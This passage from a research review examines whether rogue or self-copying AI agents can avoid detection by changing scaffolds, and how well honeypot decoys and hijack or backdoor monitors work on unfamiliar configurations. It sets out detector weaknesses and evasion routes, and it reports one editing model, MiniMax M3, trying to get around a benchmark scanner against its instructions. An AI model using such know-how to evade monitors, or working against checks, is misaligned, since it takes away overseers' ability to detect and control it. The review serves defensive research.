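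GPT-6 Astra rarely has this problem because it sets its own time limits on most commands (56% to 67% of them in Pi). Kimi K3 had a different problem in OpenHands, where it kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This safeguard ended 55 runs, 48 of them because of the incomplete edit command, and only one of the 55 scored above zero.

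In these cases the model's ability stays the same, but only some scaffolds let it recover from a mistake. An operator could fix some of the causes with little work, for example by adding a time limit to the command line. But to notice the problem, the operator first has to test the new scaffold on realistic tasks and read through the failures.

### Are weaker models more sensitive?

A small model may depend on its scaffold for things that a large model does unprompted, such as checking that a file exists before reporting that a task is finished. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a scaffold for models small enough to run on a laptop. Whenever the model claims to be finished, the scaffold checks the working folder and rejects the claim if the checks fail. Wang and Huang compared it with three existing scaffolds by running four open-weight models on 18 tasks each and scoring the files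 the agents produced. Mingbird's average score was 0.886 out of 1, compared with 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405 for the others.

The smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B, scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of the other three scaffolds. Across those three, 31 of its 54 runs scored zero. It stopped within two minutes in 53 of the 54, although it had at least 90 minutes. Usually it had abandoned the task or never properly started it.

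Wang and Huang designed the winning scaffold, Mingbird, themselves. The test also favoured it because everything ran on Windows, while the rival scaffolds were built mainly for large cloud models and other operating systems. A separate experiment on 18 new tasks gives a better idea of how much Mingbird's checks contribute. Switching off five of the six checks that act when the model tries to finish lowered the score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). This effect is substantial but much smaller than the gap between Mingbird and its rivals.

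Other evidence that weaker models are more sensitive to the scaffold is mixed. Li and colleagues report that Harness-Bench, another 2026 comparison of models and scaffolds, found this pattern, and the results for Inkling are consistent with it. Starace had also predicted it, but found it only on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively.

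The weakest model in *When Agents Fail*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, generally had smaller gaps between scaffolds than MiniMax M3. A model that fails most tasks with every scaffold can't lose many points when the scaffold changes, so its sensitivity is easier to see as a ratio. On Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro's best scaffold scored only 6 points higher than its worst but solved three times as many tasks (six instead of two, which is too few to be sure of the ratio).

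Very small models seem to need a scaffold that makes up for their weaknesses, and a careless change could leave them almost useless. Among larger models, sensitivity to the scaffold depends more on particular habits, such as Kimi K3's malformed edits, than on general ability, so stronger models do not always tolerate a change better.

### Leaving the developer's own scaffold

AI companies can train a model in the scaffold they sell with it, so the model might do worse elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may explain why Claude models do exceptionally well in Claude Code, but say their data can't show it.

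The results of Li and colleagues suggest that a model can usually switch from its developer's scaffold to another without losing much performance, if the operator chooses well. Claude Opus 5 scored 3.5 points lower in the best alternative to Claude Code on a benchmark of general computer tasks, 1.1 points lower on professional work and 7.9 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 2 to 5 points higher in the best alternative to Codex on all three. DeepSeek V4 Pro had its lowest score in DeepSeek Harness on two of the three benchmarks and its highest there on the third. Choosing the best alternative after seeing the scores slightly overstates its performance, because its top score may be partly due to luck.

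A poor choice of scaffold can substantially reduce task success, at least for Claude. Claude Opus 5 scored 11 to 19 points lower in its worst scaffold than in Claude Code, while GPT-6 Astra never scored more than about 7 points below its result in Codex.

These comparisons don't show how the companies trained their models. Li and colleagues cite two training studies that offer more direct evidence. In one, agents trained in a minimal scaffold performed much worse when their tools changed. In the other, further training raised a Qwen model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its developer's scaffold, and by 22.6 points in Codex. One explanation is that the model was already used to Qwen Code and had more to learn in Codex. If so, an operator could recover some of the loss by retraining the model, but avoiding retraining is the main attraction of changing only the scaffold.

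### New scaffolds and the effort of tuning them

Most of these studies use scaffolds that have already been refined, whereas an operator trying to avoid recognition may want a new one. The time engineers put into a scaffold can make a large difference to task success. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little effort to get the best out of it, and 62.2% with much more. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its work on how long a task AI agents can complete. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list a case in which engineers raised an unchanged model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing the instructions, the checks and some of the code between the model and its tools. Software can now do some of this tuning.

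Tuning isn't always necessary, though. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did very well on the repaired SWE-bench Pro in mini-swe-agent, a small scaffold. The openJiuwen agent is an even better example, because Li and colleagues assembled it themselves from parts of a public framework and didn't tune it for particular models or tasks. It gave Kimi K3 its best score on all three benchmarks, and it gave four of the five models their best scores on general computer tasks. A new scaffold can therefore perform as well as established ones, at least when its parts are sound.

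A larger budget does not reliably make up for an unsuitable scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Repeated attempts help, but may not make up the difference. In *When Agents Fail*, Kimi K2.7 solved 11% of GitHub problems per attempt in Codex and 29% when given four attempts at each problem. In OpenCode, it solved 49% with one attempt at each.

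### What a change costs an operator

*When Agents Fail* reports a measure called Fit, which gives a rough idea of how much performance a model loses when its scaffold is changed arbitrarily. Fit is the model's score in one scaffold divided by its score in the best of the four scaffolds, calculated for each benchmark and then averaged. It counts only runs that ended properly. A Fit of 80 means that the model keeps, on average, 80% of its best score.

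Fit averaged 87 for OpenCode, 77 for Pi, 74 for Codex and 64 for DeepAgents across three models. An operator who picked one of the four scaffolds at random would get, on average, 73% of the best performance with MiniMax M3, 71% with Kimi K2.7 and 83% with Qwen3.6. OpenCode would be a safe choice without testing, because it was the best for two models and close to the best for the third. But it is a popular scaffold that defenders can easily study in advance.

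Token use is even harder to predict. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it also solved fewer tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in extreme cases, the cost of reaching a given score differed about a hundredfold between scaffolds. When an operator runs an open-weight model privately, extra tokens use more processor time and make the agent slower.

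Some of that token use comes from runs that go badly wrong. When Qwen3.6 worked on GitHub problems in Pi, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens accounted for 83% of the total. Dan and colleagues found that a typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as a typical successful one. A limit on tokens or time would reduce this use, but it might stop some runs that were about to succeed.

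A scaffold can also run without errors and still produce poor results, so an operator who checks only for errors could choose the wrong one. *When Agents Fail* tested Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that continues over several simulated days. Every run in Codex and 99% of those in Pi ended properly, but the average score in both was only 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents, barely half the runs ended properly, yet the average score was 59. In Pi, the model often reasoned about what to do next and then issued no command, but the runs in which this happened scored only slightly worse than the others, so the missing commands can't explain the whole difference.

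The earlier formula for self-copying agents, *R* = *p* × *n*, shows when switching scaffolds is worth a loss in task success. If switching affected copying as much as it affected Terminal-Bench 4 scores, moving Kimi K3 from openJiuwen to Pi would cut *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, from 29% to 11%. The agent would then have to survive for 2.6 times as many attempts (*n*) to keep *R* the same. If the effect on copying were closer to that on the repaired SWE-bench Pro, GLM-5.3 could switch scaffolds with almost no drop in *p*, and even a small delay in detection would make the switch worthwhile.

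Changing the scaffold therefore reduces task success only a little for a capable open-weight model doing work that it finds easy, but often reduces it a lot for a very small model or one near the limit of its abilities. Self-copying is probably still near that limit for many open-weight models, given that Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in only a third of Palisade's attempts against easy targets. An operator may still find a new scaffold that works well for such a model, but will usually have to try several.

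## Whether detectors work on scaffolds they have not seen

A new scaffold in which an agent still works well does not help an operator evade detection if detectors recognise the model there too. Researchers can check this with a held-out scaffold test, fitting a detector on runs from some scaffolds and trying it on runs from another.

High accuracy in an ordinary test doesn't show that a detector works on new scaffolds. Researchers usually shuffle all their runs and set some aside for testing, so every scaffold in the test also appears in the training data. A detector can then score well by learning each combination of model and scaffold separately. With 15 models and three scaffolds, it would learn 45 patterns, and none of them would necessarily hold in a fourth scaffold. The high scores that Wang and colleagues report for LIDAR have this limitation, because their method uses separate references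 for each scaffold.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar objection to safety tests that put questions to a bare model. A scaffold gives the model far more input than a questionnaire does, and the input is more complex. The paper therefore argues that inferring an agent's behaviour from a model's answers rests on a strong, unsubstantiated assumption. Expecting a detector that works on one scaffold to work on another is a comparable assumption, and it also needs evidence.

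A test on an unseen scaffold should report the detector's accuracy on familiar scaffolds, its accuracy on the unseen one, and the accuracy of guessing. In the browsing experiments of *Known By Their Actions*, detectors scored at least 80% on the scaffold they were trained on, either Midscene.js or Browser Use, but did about as well as guessing on the other. *Say Shibboleth* reports a very different result for agents that attack computers.

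### Decoys that require some writing

The defender in *Say Shibboleth* sees only the requests that reach the target and the commands an intruder runs on it. Defenders rarely get more than that. In one real campaign, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model as DeepSeek and the scaffold as Hermes Agent, but only because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

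The researchers built honeypot services that give an agent something useful only after it does something revealing. One service imitates an internal desk that approves technical changes. It releases credentials only after the agent files a plan, a notice to the control room and other short texts. The name "Shibboleth" comes from a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of that word revealed their origin.

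The services collect two kinds of evidence about the model. One is the name the agent declares. Three of the four services require the connecting software to state its model, as if this were a routine part of connecting. Agents declared their true name at some point in 89% of runs, but they also gave a false one in 32%. In one run, Grok 4.6 sent 123 declarations with 69 different spellings or names, including its own. The identification rule therefore discards placeholders and the names of retired models, then accepts the first valid name that remains. It was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name declared. The rule needs no reference data, so it can name a model that the defender has never studied.

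Asking openly worked much better than trying to trick the agents. In a separate comparison, agents gave the true name in 14 of 15 runs with the routine request. They gave it in none of 30 runs with a prompt injection, which is planted text meant to give the agent new instructions, and every agent recognised the injection as an attack.

The other kind of evidence is how the agent writes. The detector splits each text into sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to the rarer ones. It then averages the texts from one run into a list of numbers, *f*. For each known model *m* there is a reference, *T*ₘ, which is the average of that model's earlier runs. The detector picks the model with the highest value of

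cos(*f* − *μ*, *T*ₘ − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average of all the enrolled runs and the cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Subtracting *μ* removes what all the models have in common, such as the standard vocabulary of a notice to a control room, and leaves the differences between them.

The researchers tested 15 models. The three main scaffolds were Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. A fourth, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5. In each run, the agent had one of seven tasks, worded in one of five ways. The tasks included finding weaknesses in the target and copying its sensitive data. The main experiments had six runs for each pairing of model and scaffold.

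### How much one interaction can reveal

A decoy is most useful if different agent configurations respond to it differently. *Say Shibboleth* expresses this with the total variation distance, which for two configurations *A* and *B* is

*TV* = ½ Σ |*p*(response) − *q*(response)|

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that *A* and *B* give a particular response, and the sum covers all possible responses. The distance is 0 if *A* and *B* give each response with the same probability, and 1 if they have no possible responses in common.

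Suppose a decoy requires a short notice. *A* begins the notice with a heading 80% of the time and *B* does so 30% of the time. The distance is

½ × (|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5

An observer who knows these habits and initially considers *A* and *B* equally likely should guess *A* if a notice has a heading and *B* if it doesn't. This guess is right for 80% of *A*'s notices and 70% of *B*'s, or 75% overall.

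The best guess between two equally likely sources is right (1 + *TV*)/2 of the time, where *TV* is the total variation distance between them. The observer picks the source more likely to produce the response, so the accuracy is half the sum of the larger probabilities. If the sources produce a response with probabilities *p* and *q*, the larger is ½(*p* + *q* + |*p* − *q*|), and summing this over all responses gives 1 + *TV*. At a distance of 0.5, a single notice provides weak evidence, but evidence from several texts adds up, and the decoys require more than one text.

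A large distance doesn't guarantee that a detector will work in a new scaffold. If the new scaffold reversed the two habits in the example, so that *A* used a heading 30% of the time and *B* 80%, the distance would still be 0.5, but an observer who kept the old rule would be right only 25% of the time. *Say Shibboleth* also averages the distance over pairs of configurations, not pairs of models, so a decoy could score well by separating scaffolds.

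Nobody can calculate the distance exactly for free text, because the number of possible notices is practically unlimited. The researchers instead had an AI agent sort recorded attacks without knowing which configuration had produced each one. Other agents then redesigned the decoys, using the sorting agent's reports and interviews with the attacking agents.

### Results with one scaffold held out

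The researchers fitted every learned part of the detector on two of the three main scaffolds and tested it on the third, holding out each scaffold in turn. They also left out one type of task at a time. The table shows the share of runs in which the detector's first choice was the right model, with 95% intervals in brackets. The tool service is a decoy MCP server, and the approval desk requires both a plan and notices.

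| | Familiar scaffolds and tasks | New task | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool service, writing only | 45% (35–55) | 36% (26–48) | 41% (30–52) |
| Approval desk, writing only | 54% (42–65) | 54% (42–66) | 51% (37–65) |
| Tool service, name and writing | 91% (85–95) | 91% (86–95) | 90% (85–95) |
| Approval desk, name and writing | 92% (89–95) | 92% (89–95) | 92% (90–95) |

In an unfamiliar scaffold, a detector that used only the agent's writing named the right model six to eight times as often as guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time among 15 models. Its accuracy was only 3 or 4 percentage points lower than in familiar scaffolds. The right model was among the detector's first three choices in 62% of runs on the tool service and 75% on the approval desk, compared with 20% for guessing. Runs in which the agent wrote no text counted as failures in these figures.

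On the tool service, a new task lowered detection accuracy more than a new scaffold did. This fits the idea that a model's wording depends more on what it is writing about than on the scaffold.

The intervals are wide, so the true loss from a new scaffold could be anywhere from zero to 10 points or more. Even a 10-point loss would leave the detector far above guessing, whereas the classifiers in *Known By Their Actions* lost nearly all their advantage over guessing. The difference is probably due to the kind of evidence each detector uses, as it was for the multiple-choice questions of Yan and colleagues. A scaffold shapes every click, but it usually passes on a notice as the model wrote it.

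### How far this result can be trusted

The combined method's accuracy of 90% to 92% is higher than the accuracy of writing alone, but it is less informative about transfer between scaffolds. The method uses the declared name whenever there is a valid one, and uses the writing only when there isn't. Reading a declared name requires no training on any scaffold, so holding one out could hardly change the result. A defender can expect this accuracy with agents that don't hide their identity.

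When the researchers told six models to conceal their identity, the accuracy of identifying them by declared name fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy from writing alone fell only from 81% to 77%. The combined method's accuracy also fell to 8%, although a revised way of combining the two kinds of evidence would have raised it to 79%. The reference data already included every model, scaffold and task, so the experiment doesn't show how well a defender would recognise an agent that was both hiding its identity and running in an unfamiliar scaffold.

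Three scaffolds is also a small number to generalise from. All three are popular general-purpose agents, so each held-out scaffold may have resembled the two in the training data. None was built to mislead an observer. An operator's own scaffold could differ from all three much more than they differ from one another. Claude Code would have made the test more varied, but the researchers didn't hold it out.

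The samples are also small, with six runs for each pairing, so holding out one scaffold leaves about 12 runs per model for building a reference. Accuracy varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. When the scaffold and task were familiar, Grok 4.6 could be identified from its writing alone in 81% of runs, but GLM-5.3 in only 21%. GLM-5.3 was easy to recognise only because it usually stated its name.

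Although the detector had no training data from the held-out scaffold, that scaffold may have influenced the design of the decoys, so it may not have been entirely new. The researchers improved the decoys by running simulated attacks with models from the same group of 15, each in a randomly chosen scaffold. A stronger test would freeze the decoys first and then use scaffolds that played no part in their development.

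The method also requires the agent to write prose. On a third service, which accepts remote logins through SSH, the researchers collected no prose and had to rely on declared names, which were right 84% of the time. They recorded the shell commands but didn't try to identify models from them. The method can't identify an agent that never meets a decoy or that attacks a server requiring no text from it. The results therefore support recognition across scaffolds from prose, a favourable kind of evidence, but don't show how well it would work from ordinary commands.

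A small trial on the open internet has recorded some real attacks. In one, the system identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, although the researchers had tested neither the model nor the harness. This suggests that parts of the method can work on a wholly unfamiliar configuration, but one case is not enough to estimate how often.

### Naming the scaffold without earlier examples

The researchers built another decoy that identifies the scaffold rather than the model. Scaffolds have fixed rules for handling tool output and commands that take too long, and these rules affect the requests that reach the target. For instance, some scaffolds hide part of a password before the model sees it. The decoy creates situations in which such rules visibly change the requests.

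The detector is relevant to unfamiliar scaffolds because its rules were not derived from recorded attacks. The researchers wrote them beforehand, after reading the default settings in the source code of about twenty scaffolds. Each observation rules out the scaffolds that would have behaved differently, ideally until only one is left.

The detector identified the right scaffold in 92% of runs across Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code, ranging from 87% to 96% by scaffold. In 44% of the runs it relied on decisive observations, which were never wrong. In most of the rest it relied on weaker clues, which failed in three runs where the model's own choices had obscured the scaffold's. Three more runs were too short to give a result.

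An operator who moves from one public scaffold to another may therefore face detection rules that defenders have already derived from the new scaffold's code. Defenders can't use the same approach to identify a private scaffold whose code they have never read. The test also can't fully separate Claude Code from its model, because Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5.

### Monitors that look for attacks and errors

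Some behaviour-based detectors look for signs that an agent is malfunctioning or under an attacker's control, rather than trying to identify it. They too could fail when the scaffold changes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines how eleven detectors and related methods were evaluated. Several of the evaluations used new tasks, new kinds of attack or replacement tools, but the audit lists none that held out a scaffold.

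*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested whether detectors trained on one model work on others. The detectors looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, such as copying files whenever a request contains the word "confidential". Sanna collected 1,198 runs from six models, simulated backdoors in half of the runs, and described each run with 51 features of its timing, actions and data use. Detectors trained on one model were right 92.7% of the time on new runs of that model, but only 49.2% of the time on runs of the other five, where guessing would have been right half the time.

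Timing features varied most between models, while the order of actions was more stable. A detector trained on data from all six models, with the model's identity as an input, reached 90.6% accuracy. That figure doesn't apply to unfamiliar models, and a defender watching an intruder might not know which model to enter. Sanna also kept only backdoored runs that differed measurably from normal ones, which makes detection easier than it might be in practice.

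Training on several models may help a detector work on a new one. *OpenClawBench* (2026) trained a detector of abnormal agent behaviour on runs from five models and tested it on 455 runs from a sixth, gpt-oss-20B. Its F1 score was 77%, compared with 79% for a version that had also been trained on gpt-oss-20B runs. GPT-5.4, which was not trained for the task, scored 48% on the same runs. The first detector flagged 16% of the runs as abnormal, the same share as in the labels, so it did not flag too many runs from the new model.

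The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to the number of training models. Sanna looked for simulated backdoors, while *OpenClawBench* looked for ordinary faults in tool use. A language model produced the labels in *OpenClawBench*, and each result comes from a single training run.

*TrajAD* (2026) trained an error detector on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks, then tested it on tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment. The detector still caught errors well, with a score of about 83%, but its ability to find the exact step that had gone wrong was more sensitive to the change in tasks. This would help a defender who only needs to know that something went wrong, but the test involved mistakes rather than attacks, and the scaffold did not change.

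*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test on new configurations, but it addresses an easier question. It predicts, partway through a run, whether an agent will complete its task, to save the cost of running benchmarks to the end. The data cover more than 21,000 runs on three benchmarks, from 16, 37 and 22 agents respectively, each a pairing of one model and one scaffold. The predictor was tested on each agent after training on the others. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of the held-out agent's runs early, and its predictions were correct for about 95% of those. Accuracy was between 89% and 97% on the other two benchmarks, even under strict controls against leaks from the training data.

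Some patterns in agents' behaviour evidently can survive a change of configuration. An agent that keeps making the same edit and getting the same error will probably fail, whichever model and scaffold it uses. But the failure predictor can let a run continue until its confidence is high, and it has data from other agents' attempts at the same tasks. A defender who has to identify an intruder on an unfamiliar task has neither advantage.

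### When the tools are unfamiliar

A new scaffold often brings new tools, and Abbasi and colleagues measured how new tools affect detectors. They studied agents hijacked by instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output, such as the text of an email. After a session ended, their detectors used the record of the agent's tool calls to classify the agent as hijacked or not.

They describe how familiar the tools are with a simple ratio:

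*κ* = calls to tools that occur in the training data / all tool calls

They call this tool coverage. In the is_even repair from the comparison of mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, the run with search and edit tools makes two of its five calls through the shell and the other three through the grep, read and edit tools. A detector that has seen only the command line would therefore have 40% coverage of that run. A detector trained on all four tools would have 100% coverage of a run that uses only the shell, even though that run looks quite different from the ones it was trained on. Coverage therefore captures only part of what a change of scaffold does.

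Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic runs with 103 tools. During testing they hid the names of more and more tools and left everything else as it was, much as if a scaffold had given its tools new names. They used AUROC to measure how well each detector ranks hijacked runs above normal ones, with 0.5 again the level of guessing. They also measured false alarms at a threshold chosen beforehand:

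| What the detector uses | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False alarms, all known | False alarms, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as run length | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| General behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| General behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

Of the three detectors, the one that learned the order of tools performed best when all the tools were familiar and worst when none were. A defender who tested only with familiar tools would have chosen it without seeing this weakness. The two detectors that used tool names had lost their advantage over the third by the time about half the calls went to unfamiliar tools.

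The cause is partly a fixable gap in the training data, which contained no unknown tools. The detector never learned how to handle them and happened to treat them as signs of an attack. When the researchers also hid a random fifth of the tool names during training, AUROC with no known tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and false alarms stayed between 5% and 7%. Some failures on new scaffolds may therefore come from how researchers train detectors rather than from a lack of evidence in the agent's behaviour.

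Detectors did almost as well on new tasks that used the same tools. Leaving a whole area of work, such as banking or coding, out of training along with its tools brought back the same problem, and the detector that learned the order of tools scored only 0.64 to 0.74. A detector that reads the text of each step can handle new tool names, but its thresholds also failed in some areas. A detector can rank runs well in a new setting and still raise far too many alarms, or miss many attacks, because the old threshold no longer fits.

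### From one benchmark to another

In their hardest test, Abbasi and colleagues ran their AgentDrift detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five models doing simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. All the detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same types of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 after training on other AgentDojo tasks, so the runs did contain evidence of hijacking.

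Some of the detectors had learned incidental features of the data. On AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of normal training runs but under 5% of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases from the planted instructions appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no normal run. A detector that relies on such clues can be nearly perfect on one benchmark and useless on the other. Detectors built to recognise models carry the same risk, because they might learn differences in how researchers recorded each scaffold's runs.

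The two benchmarks have different tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful hijack. Abbasi and colleagues say their evidence doesn't show which difference caused this failure, so it can't be attributed to the scaffold.

One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It has a language model read the user's request and the agent's actions, and judge whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. It had no training on either benchmark and scored 0.93 on AgentDojo with either Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. Meta had evaluated the judge's instructions on AgentDojo, so the score may be somewhat inflated.

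Even this monitor would produce mostly false alarms if hijacks were rare. Let *π* be the share of sessions that are hijacked, *T* the share of hijacked sessions that the monitor flags and *F* the share of normal ones that it flags. The share of alarms that are right is

*πT* / [*πT* + (1 − *π*)*F*]

With Llama as the judge, AlignmentCheck flagged 90% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17.3% of the normal ones. If 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked, it would raise 18 correct alarms and about 170 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, about a third of the alarms would be correct on AgentDojo, but only one in eighteen on AgentDrift. False alarms are much less of a problem for honeypots because they have few legitimate visitors, which is another reason honeypot results may not carry over to ordinary servers.

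AlignmentCheck also depends on knowing what the user asked for. It therefore suits a company monitoring its own agents, where a hijacked agent departs from an honest request. When a user tells an agent to break into a computer, the agent's actions match the request, so there is no departure to detect. The computer's owner also sees neither the request nor the agent's record of what it did.

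## How fast scaffolds and detectors can each be changed

If a detector does badly on a new scaffold, the problem lasts only until defenders collect examples and update it. If the operator changes scaffolds again before the update each time, the detector never catches up. The operator's advantage depends on how long each side takes and how much accuracy the detector loses in the meantime.

Switching to an existing scaffold can take minutes. Building and tuning a new one can take engineers weeks, but language models can now do much of the work.

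### Software that builds scaffolds

Automated systems improve a scaffold by editing its code and instructions without changing the model's weights. An early example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), an agent that revises its own scaffold. Several systems from 2026 use one model to edit the scaffold and another to do tasks in it.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, compared nine models as editors. All of them started from the same minimal scaffold, which could only run shell commands and submit an answer, and DeepSeek V4 Flash always did the tasks. Each round of the search had four steps:

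1. The editing model reads the scores and recorded runs of earlier versions.
2. It looks for the causes of failures and changes the scaffold's code.
3. DeepSeek V4 Flash attempts 160 practice tasks in the new version.
4. The editing model sees the results and decides whether to keep the change.

The search could last for up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps by the editing model or 48 hours. The researchers then tested the final scaffold on 448 new tasks, with these scores out of 100:

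| Scaffold | Web search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal starting version | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Edited by GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Edited by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

In two days or less, GPT-5.6 Sol came within about a point of the human-built scaffolds, one for each kind of task. That gap could be chance, because identical versions of one scaffold scored up to 2.2 points apart on the practice tasks. But most of the improvement was in web search, where the starting version had no search tool and the editing models added one. Popular scaffolds usually include such a tool, so an operator who downloaded one would gain much less from this kind of editing.

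Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the editing model cost over $500 per search. GLM-5.2 cost under $40, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which still raised the overall score to 39.1, cost under $1. These figures exclude the cost of trying each version. Some practice tasks needed three attempts, so a round took 224 runs and a full search took 4,480 runs of up to an hour each. For an operator with few processors, these runs could take longer than the editing.

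*HarnessX* (2026) gave its editing model a budget of 100 to 175 million tokens per benchmark, roughly what Kimi K3 used in Pi to solve 75 to 135 tasks from the repaired SWE-bench Pro. *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026) used a smaller search, with six rounds of up to 50 tasks. GPT-5.5 edited the scaffold while a small Qwen model did the tasks, and the researchers then ran the resulting scaffold unchanged with 17 other open-weight models. An operator could also run one search and try the scaffold with several models, although it may not suit all of them.

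A longer search doesn't always end with a better scaffold. In *Evo-Bench*, Qwen3.6-27B reached 49.7 on the practice tasks in round 10. In round 15 it added a faulty check that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks, and it finished with a version that scored 45.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced its best version in round 3 but submitted a worse one from round 15. A person could avoid this by keeping the version with the highest score.

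Changing the scaffold can also fix only some of a model's failures. Tian, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, used a similar search on a planning benchmark and raised the score of Qwen3.5-4B from 0.16 to 0.30 on new tasks. The model delivered a plan on 90% of them, up from 55%, and got stuck in loops less often. However, the plans still had mistakes in their content, and the researchers recommend retraining the model to fix them.

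An operator who only wants more successes may not need a new scaffold. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automated searches for better scaffolds with simpler ways of giving a model more computation while it works. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the searches did no better than the simpler methods with comparable computation, and the scaffolds they produced helped little on new tasks. Searches did better when they built a scaffold for one particular task, beating the comparison method by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games.

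### Searching for success and searching for difference

All of these searches reward task success, so any change in how recognisable the agent is would be a side effect. Even so, they can produce many different scaffolds. While preparing *Evo-Bench*, Huang and colleagues ran four searches with different editing models. These produced 73 tested scaffolds, or 65 without exact copies, which is enough for an operator to use a different one each week for more than a year.

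But scaffolds with different code can still make an agent act almost the same way. Successive versions in a search often differ by a single instruction or time limit. Even GPT-5.6 Sol mostly made local changes, such as adding web tools, giving separate instructions for each kind of task and handling empty answers. It left the planning, memory and final check primitive. A new web tool would be obvious in a log of tool names, but a detector that analyses an agent's prose might miss all of these changes. Nobody has tested how well a detector recognises DeepSeek V4 Flash across the 65 versions, though the experiment would be cheap and useful.

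A search could favour scaffolds that avoid a detector if detection lowered the score. Something like this happened in *Evo-Bench*, which scanned web results for leaked benchmark answers and gave a score of zero to attempts that had used them. One editing model, MiniMax M3, tried to get around the scanner despite instructions not to conceal the agent's actions. A separate audit of the recorded runs revealed this.

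The case shows that a model may work against a check that lowers its score, even when nobody asked it to. It doesn't show that a search can hide a model's habits, because that scanner looked for known text.

An operator searching for a scaffold that avoids detection would also need to know when a version had been detected. Defenders rarely publish their detectors, and an operator who tests against a live target might learn only that the agent lost access, which can happen for many other reasons. With so little feedback, the search would be slow and would resemble the natural selection described earlier for rogue AI lineages. An operator with a copy of the detector could search much faster, so defenders have a reason to keep some of their reference data private.

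### What it takes to enrol a model

Updating a detector can take very little work. To update the writing-based detector in *Say Shibboleth* for a new model, a defender runs a few simulated attacks with that model and adds the average of its texts to the references, without retraining anything. Defenders could do this on the day a company releases an open-weight model.

The decoys also need updating, because a decoy becomes less effective once attackers know about it. The automated redesign described earlier needs only 15 simulated attacks per round, three by each of five models.

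LIDAR, the method that sets an agent six small coding jobs, needs more data. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged over OpenCode and OpenHands, was 93.99% with nine samples per model and 95.14% with 15. Each sample takes six runs, so enrolling one model in one scaffold takes 54 to 90 runs. To reject unknown models as well, they used another 15 samples from each enrolled model, for a total of up to 180 runs.

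Each scaffold needs its own references, so adding one model in three scaffolds takes 162 to 270 runs, and adding one scaffold for all 24 models takes 1,296 to 2,160. These counts exclude the extra samples needed to reject unknown models. If a run took five minutes and a defender could do 20 at once, the largest of these jobs would take nine hours.

Computing time is therefore unlikely to slow defenders down when they can install the scaffold themselves. They can't install one that an operator has written and kept private. They may record an attack made with it, but they would need to learn from another source which model was used before they could use the recording as a reference.

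### How long a new configuration goes unnoticed

Defenders can't enrol an unfamiliar configuration until somebody notices it. Reports from 2026 show that attacks with AI agents can take months to become public.

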